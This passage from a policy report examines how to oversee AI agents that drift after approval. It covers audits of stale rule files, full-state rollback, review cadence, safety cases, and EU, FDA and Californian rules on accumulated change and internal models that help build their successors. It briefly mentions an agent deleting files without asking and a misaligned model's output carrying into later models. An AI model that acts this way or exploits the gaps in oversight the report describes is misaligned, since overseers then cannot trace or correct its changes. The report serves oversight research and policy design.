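|---|---|---|
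| Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Precision was between 93% and 100% in every run, so a person who reads an audit report will waste little time on false alarms. But a short report doesn't mean that the rules are in order. The test overstated how well the audits find errors, because most of the planted errors were wrong file names, counts and schedules, which another file directly contradicted. The audits did much worse on errors about what a script does, finding only a third of them.

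Repeating the audit helps only to a limited extent because the runs tend to miss the same statements. Three Sonnet runs together found 64% of the stale statements, whereas they would have found about 87% if each had missed half at random. All nine runs by the three models missed the same 12 statements. Of five stale statements that only the history of changes could expose, the nine runs found two. An audit of this type would probably miss a rule that depends on backups another department has stopped making. Even the 50% detection rate for a single run may be an overestimate, since an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 statements.

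A rule can also be accurate but no longer needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reran five tasks that had gone wrong, with and without the rule or check added afterwards. Sonnet 5.5 completed four of them. In three, the old mistake didn't recur even without the fix, perhaps because the model was newer. In the fourth, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the automatic check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a company could afford to retest many of its rules whenever it changes models. But three runs can't show that a mistake has gone for good, and some of these trials never reached the point where the fix would have mattered.

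The study covers one repository and one author, who designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and approved the answer key. Its percentages may not carry over to a company's rule files. The growth of the rule text is more likely to carry over, because people generally find it easier to add a rule after a mistake than to show that an old one is safe to delete.

### Restoring every layer together

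When a check finds a decline, the company needs an earlier version to restore. Restoring only the readable part may not be enough, as Tallam's experiment with a restored self-description suggested. A full-state rollback returns the instructions, memory, tools and weights to the same earlier point in time.

The company first stops the agent so that it can't store anything new, then restores every layer from one saved copy and confirms that the files match. Before returning the agent to service, the company repeats the baseline tests. If the old scores don't return, something outside the saved copy has changed, perhaps the provider's model or the data that a tool supplies.

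The company has to keep saved copies for longer than a decline takes to detect. If a running sum with weekly readings takes six weeks to set off an alarm, last week's copy already contains the fault. But going back to a copy from two months ago also discards two months of useful learning, such as customers' new addresses and corrections to old errors. The company can set the discarded memories aside and restore the ones that somebody has checked, though checking takes time. Restoring them all at once might bring back the unwanted behaviour.

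A rollback cannot recall an email or recover a file that the agent deleted outside the saved copy. The agent's work may also have entered other systems. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that OpenAI wants every later use of a misaligned model to be easy to identify, so that the company can undo the effects of the model's output. This matters most at a laboratory whose models write code or training data for their successors, because restoring an old model's weights does not remove what it has already contributed to the next one.

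### How often to review the whole system

Tallam argues that the review schedule should depend on the deepest layer that changes, not the layer that is easiest to read. If review is delayed, a change can spread to deeper layers. Suppose an agent's character file changes every day, its memory changes every hour, and the company retrains its weights on the first of each month using the past month's sessions. On the 30th, restoring the file and the memory would still undo everything since the last training. After the next training, some of those changes would be in the weights. The best time for a full review is therefore just before the training.

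Tallam's rule is less helpful for an agent whose deepest changing layer is memory, because nobody can do a full review every hour. Automated measurements have to track the agent between reviews. A person could then review the system before the agent condenses its memories into general rules, because afterward it is harder to trace a change to the experience that caused it.

Reviewing by the calendar also lets more changes build up between reviews when a company speeds up. At Anthropic's rate in May 2026, a monthly review would have covered about 75,000 changes. By September, it would have covered about 900,000. With a limit on unreviewed changes, reviews come due sooner as the pace increases. The company counts the changes since the last assessment of the whole system, and merging stops when the count reaches the limit.

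If no revision can lower a score by more than half a point without failing its own test, a limit of ten revisions between reviews caps the total loss at 5 points. In practice, larger losses often pass the tests, so this figure is only a rough guide. Developers could also bundle changes to stay under the limit, as they could with a limit on pull requests. Weighting the count by risk tier would be fairer, because an edit to a system prompt or a test would count for more than a corrected comment.

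The limit needn't stop work often. Suppose a team merges ten revisions a day that could affect behaviour, the limit is 100 and a full assessment takes two days. If the team saves a copy for assessment at the 80th revision, the result arrives as the count reaches 100. If the result is good, the count drops to 20, the number of revisions made during the assessment. Work stops only if the assessment is late or finds a problem.

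### Safety cases for continued training

A comparison with a baseline can show that a system has become worse, but not that it was safe enough to begin with. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, so that a company would have to explain why a system was safe enough to train as well as to release.

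OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The UK government's AI Security Institute has also shifted its attention to earlier stages, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

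*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, describes the procedure OpenAI has in mind. The training team makes the case that the model's training, confinement and monitoring are good enough. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case goes to several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. If a new problem undermines the case, such as the discovery of a security hole, the company has to activate a plan for pausing all the related runs.

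A safety case suits accumulated change because it makes an argument about the whole model. Nobody can read a change to the weights, so such an argument is more useful than an approval of each update. A safety case also records its assumptions, which an ordinary approval often doesn't. If the case for a run assumes that the model can't reach the internet, and somebody later opens a connection, anyone who checks the document can at least recognise the problem.

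In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes relying on safety cases to decide how fast AI should advance. He argues that requiring a company to convince outside auditors before it deploys a model acts too late and ignores other dangers, such as the theft of the company's research. He also thinks that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would then have to rely on judgement without clear principles, under strong pressure to continue, and could approve dangerous work. A lesser concern for him is that safety cases might also cause pauses that are too long. For now, he would prefer simpler limits, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after making it.

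OpenAI's proposal answers part of this because it applies before and during training, but it doesn't answer the most serious objection, which is about judgement. The senior leaders with a veto work for the company that wants the model, and a well-written argument can persuade people who want to be persuaded. The dissenting report should help if its author doesn't suffer for writing it. thezvi is unsure that the proposal would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI carries it out in full. A safety case can help people notice accumulated change, even if it doesn't prove that the model is safe, by making them look at the whole model and write down what they are relying on.

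### Whether these checks slow releases too much

People who have to ship a product usually reply that every additional check delays it, and OpenAI's own account supports them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. It acknowledges that the company's requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

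Stronger safeguards around training are expensive too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security for research had caused "significant costs and delays". OpenAI estimated that models covered by its expanded monitoring needed 20% more computing power to run. Under the new rules, staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Most of this spending went on containing models rather than measuring how they had changed, so these figures are of little use for estimating the resources a baseline comparison would need.

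Checking the whole system takes few working hours compared with reading every change. Suppose a company spends five hours a week reading baseline comparisons and has ten people spend one full week a month assessing the system. That comes to about 420 hours a month. The earlier estimate for reading every change at Anthropic was 5,000 hours a day. Even if the invented 420 hours is ten times too low, a month of whole-system review would take less time than reading one day's changes.

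Testing the whole system doesn't replace reading the code, because it doesn't find every bug or keep people's understanding of the code current. The 420 hours would be in addition to whatever reading the company's risk tiers still require. That is a small addition for a large laboratory, but it would occupy ten people for a week. A team of five would have to make do with the automated readings and a few hours of comparison.

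The methods differ in how much delay they cause, apart from how much labour they require. The company can keep shipping while it uses a running sum or a baseline comparison, and is interrupted only when the method finds a problem or raises a false alarm. The restricted gate adds the time needed to run an automated test. A safety case delays every training run it covers, even if the model behaves well. The objection about speed is therefore fair for safety cases but weak for the other methods. Unnoticed faults also take time, and nearly seven weeks passed between the first of the three Claude Code changes and the last repair.

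A company under pressure is more likely to loosen these checks than to abandon them. It could raise h after an inconvenient alarm, increase the limit from 100 revisions to 300 before a launch, or declare the current version the new baseline. Each decision might look reasonable at the time, but together they would weaken the review, just as small revisions weaken a system. The settings therefore need their own baseline, and someone outside the team trying to ship should have to approve any change to them.

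## Rules on systems that keep changing after approval

A company that sets its own limit on unreviewed changes can also loosen it. A law can take that choice away by requiring a new assessment once a product has changed enough. But lawmakers have to decide how much change is enough, which earlier version to compare with, and whether the duty starts before or after the product reaches customers.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

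The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. For some products, an independent body carries out the assessment. Among the systems that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric ones currently involve such a body, so companies will often carry out any new assessment themselves.

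Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, reproduced by the European Commission, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

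These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its release also don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A broad plan avoids later assessments, but the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A plan to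 "retrain every month" would be a weak safeguard unless it also limited how much the results could change.

The Act's reference point is better than that of most review logs, because the provider compares a change with the first assessment rather than with last week's version. But the definition refers to "a change" in the singular and doesn't require providers to add small changes together. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that helps to enforce the Act, could require a periodic check of whether minor updates have together become substantial, which suggests that the Act doesn't already clearly require one. CERRE warns that such checks would add to the compliance burden, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series, have an interest in keeping that burden low. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, which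 could reveal a decline if they measure the right things.

Adding up one product's changes may still not be enough. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards, with tighter alarm limits for patients the first system rated high-risk. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores with a different meaning and may give worse warnings, although nobody has changed it and neither system by itself has undergone a substantial modification.

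If a high-risk system was already on the market when the duties begin, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a system in November 2027 and then makes only small changes might avoid a first assessment for years. The rule also gives the company a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

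### Drift without an update

The definition is hardest to apply when behaviour changes during use. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, an agent chooses from a documented list of tools or learns only within one session. Its provider foresaw this behaviour, so the agent hasn't been modified if the assessment covered it. In the second, an agent updates its weights from its work, and it may have been modified unless the provider assessed that learning in advance. In the third, an agent builds up memory across sessions or combines its tools in ways nobody expected.

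In the third case, the agent drifts without an update that anyone could assess. The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law assumes that somebody puts the modified product on the market or into service again, whereas a drifting agent just stays in service. Nannini and colleagues argue that without a record of the agent's state, substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design", because the provider can't tell a real shift from ordinary variation.

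They recommend saving the agent's tools, memory and permissions at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the version that passed the assessment, and deciding in advance how large a difference triggers a reassessment. This is similar to the engineering practice of comparing a system with an approved baseline, and it has the same limits.

Article 12 of the Act also supports such a comparison. It requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, including those that help to identify a possible substantial modification. In the earlier example, the log might contain every deletion the server agent made without asking. Somebody would still have to calculate the rate of these deletions and compare it with the rate at the time of approval.

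Article 14 requires effective human oversight while the system is in use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an approval step in the design isn't enough, and that the provider needs records of which actions reached a person, what that person decided and why. These records would be more informative than most review logs, but they wouldn't prove that the person was paying attention, which was the problem in Anthropic's test of permission requests.

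When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the high-risk duties were due to begin that August. Their view that agents with untraceable drift can't lawfully enter the EU market as high-risk systems is a reasonable reading of the requirements, but the duties have since been postponed, so it now describes a future obligation. The delay gives providers time to build the records and standards bodies time to finish the technical standards, whose lateness was one reason for the postponement.

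### How the FDA adds up small changes

American rules for medical devices deal with accumulated change more directly. Many devices need a clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called a 510(k), which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new clearance if a later change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use.

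The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this to software. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA still lists it as final. Each time a maker changes the device, it should compare the new version with the one most recently cleared. If the changes since then together cross the threshold, the maker should submit a new 510(k), even if the latest change is trivial. If they don't, the maker must document the change. When it makes several changes at once, it should assess them separately and together.

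The word "could" makes this rule stricter than one that applies only after a measured decline. If the maker's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker needs a new clearance even if every test goes as expected. That helps with small software changes, whose effects are often hard to distinguish from random variation in test results. The rule also applies to improvements, because a significant effect can be good or bad.

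However, the maker decides whether its changes have crossed the threshold for a new submission. It has to keep records of those changes and show them to an FDA investigator on request, but if it wrongly decides that no submission is needed, the agency may not find out for some time. The reference version also changes whenever the FDA clears a new one. If each clearance accepted a small loss, the losses could add up, as they did in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon.

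For AI software, a maker can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and the risks they carry. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission. As with the European exemption, how much protection the plan gives depends on how tightly it limits the results of the changes.

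### One product updated ten times

An invented product shows where the approaches differ. A program reads brain scans of adults and moves those with signs of bleeding to the front of the queue. At its first assessment, it catches 95% of bleeds. The company then makes ten updates, including seven routine retrainings that each lower this figure by half a percentage point. Neither regime sets a numerical limit, so this example assumes that everyone regards a 2-point fall as significant and a half-point fall as minor.

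| Update | Bleeds caught afterwards | New assessment under the EU Act if each change counts alone | Under the EU Act if changes count together | New FDA submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: security patch | 95% | No | No | No |
| 2: repair that restores the approved behaviour | 95% | No | No | No |
| 3 to 5: three retrainings | 93.5% | No | No | No |
| 6: fourth retraining | 93% | No | Yes | Yes |
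| 7 to 9: three more retrainings | 91.5% | No | No | No |
| 10: use extended to children | 91.5% for adults | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each change counts alone, nothing in the decline triggers the EU rule until the program's purpose changes. Even then, the company might not notice the decline, because the Commission's guide to product law doesn't require it to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. It might therefore reuse its original results for adults when it adds children. Under the FDA's guidance, the submission for the tenth update should also describe other relevant changes since the last clearance, which gives a reviewer a reason to ask about the retrainings.

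Adding up the changes catches the decline at the sixth update. But if the regulator or assessor accepts the program at 93%, that figure becomes the new reference. The next three retrainings lower it by only 1.5 points more, leaving the program 3.5 points worse than when it started.

An advance plan could reveal the decline sooner or not at all, depending on what it compares each update against. If it allowed retraining as long as the program caught at least 94% of bleeds, updates 3 and 4 would qualify but update 5 would not. If it allowed each version to be up to half a percentage point worse than the one before, all seven would qualify. Regulators should therefore pay more attention to a plan's reference point than to the number of updates it allows.

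The example assumes the company knows the true rates. With 400 bleeds in each test, even a 2-point fall could be due to chance, so a company that waited for statistical proof might not submit anything at the sixth update. Under the FDA's "could" standard, it shouldn't wait for that proof.

### What frontier developers must disclose

The laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, rely more on disclosure than on approval. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a developer has to meet its disclosure duties, mainly by publishing a transparency report, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to deploy the model.

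Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. In it, they explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore treat the same series of updates differently. A company could also compare each version only with the one before and never reach its own threshold.

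SB 53 covers some internal use. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must describe how the company governs its own use of frontier models and protects the weights of unreleased ones. A large developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

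The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the annual outside audits and the safety procedures before training that were in an earlier California bill, SB 1047. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit could be a good time to compare the current system with the one from a year earlier. But an auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own procedures could find that every change was properly approved and still miss how much the system had changed overall.

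According to the Associated Press, the companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that shortened its reviews under pressure would risk its reputation but not a legal penalty.

### Models that never leave the company

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and doesn't release it. The model writes training code for a successor, which the laboratory releases in June. A duty that begins at release applies to the successor in June, after the first model has written the code.

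| Rule | When the duty begins | Whether it covers the January model |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | When the system goes on the market or into service, including the provider's own use for its intended purpose | Probably not, because writing training code isn't a listed high-risk use |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | When the model goes on the market | Uncertain |
| SB 53 transparency report | At deployment | No |
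| SB 53 framework and internal-use summaries | While a large developer uses frontier models internally | Yes, but the developer needs no approval |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only as far as the company chooses |

The European position on general-purpose models is uncertain because two parts of the Act support different conclusions. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also generally exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. But CERRE notes that the second exemption excludes models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful ones. It also doesn't cover an internal model that a service for customers comes to depend on. A model that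 writes most of a product's code might fit that description, though CERRE doesn't discuss this case.

The Californian summaries are the clearest legal duty on internal use, but they don't allow close examination of revisions. At the rate Anthropic reported in September 2026, a company would merge about 2.7 million changes in 90 days. A laboratory that finishes a new internal model every month or two might also use two or three of them between summaries. The summaries concern catastrophic risk, so they might never mention a gradual loss of caution that fell short of that. They go to a state office, and outsiders can't use them to check the company's account.

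If the duties extended to internal use, regulators would have to decide which versions to cover, which would be difficult. If every experimental version counted, a laboratory might have to report on thousands of models that it discards within hours. A duty that began when a model first got permission to change shared code or training data would be easier to apply, and would cover the use that matters most for later revisions. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period also starts before release, when a much more capable model is ready to help build its successor.

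### Delayed fixes and equal delays

Companies that have to seek approval for updates may put off useful ones. Under the FDA's rules, for example, a change meant to significantly reduce a known risk will probably need a new clearance, and the maker can't sell the changed device until it gets one. Patients keep facing the risk in the meantime.

The device industry made a similar argument when the FDA tried to update its general guidance on changes in 2011. Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance* (2017) reports that companies claimed the draft would have "exponentially increased" submissions, and that Congress had it withdrawn in 2012. The withdrawal shows how strong the opposition was, but the companies' prediction was never tested because the draft never took effect, and they had an interest in avoiding submissions.

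The FDA's 2017 guidance removes some of the delay. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity or to restore the cleared behaviour usually needs no new clearance. If just one of several independent changes needs clearance, the maker can introduce the others immediately. The maker can therefore often reverse a bad update quickly, and the delay falls mainly on fixes that make the device behave in a new way, which are also the most likely to introduce new faults.

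The counterargument, made earlier, is that if all companies wait, none falls behind its rivals during review. This argument is theoretical, and neither the medical-device rules nor SB 53 tests it well for frontier AI.

The delay also has to be real and roughly equal across competitors. SB 53 sets the same minimum disclosure for competitors but requires no delay. In Europe, a large company with experienced lawyers may get a broad plan for changes through its first assessment and then update freely, while a smaller one has to stop and reassess.

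When the delay starts also matters. A delay that still allowed internal use would barely affect a company that cares more about building the next model than selling the current one, and the rule could even encourage it to keep its best model internal for longer. To give rivals the same minimum delay in the race to build the next model, the wait would have to begin before a company uses its current model to develop a successor.
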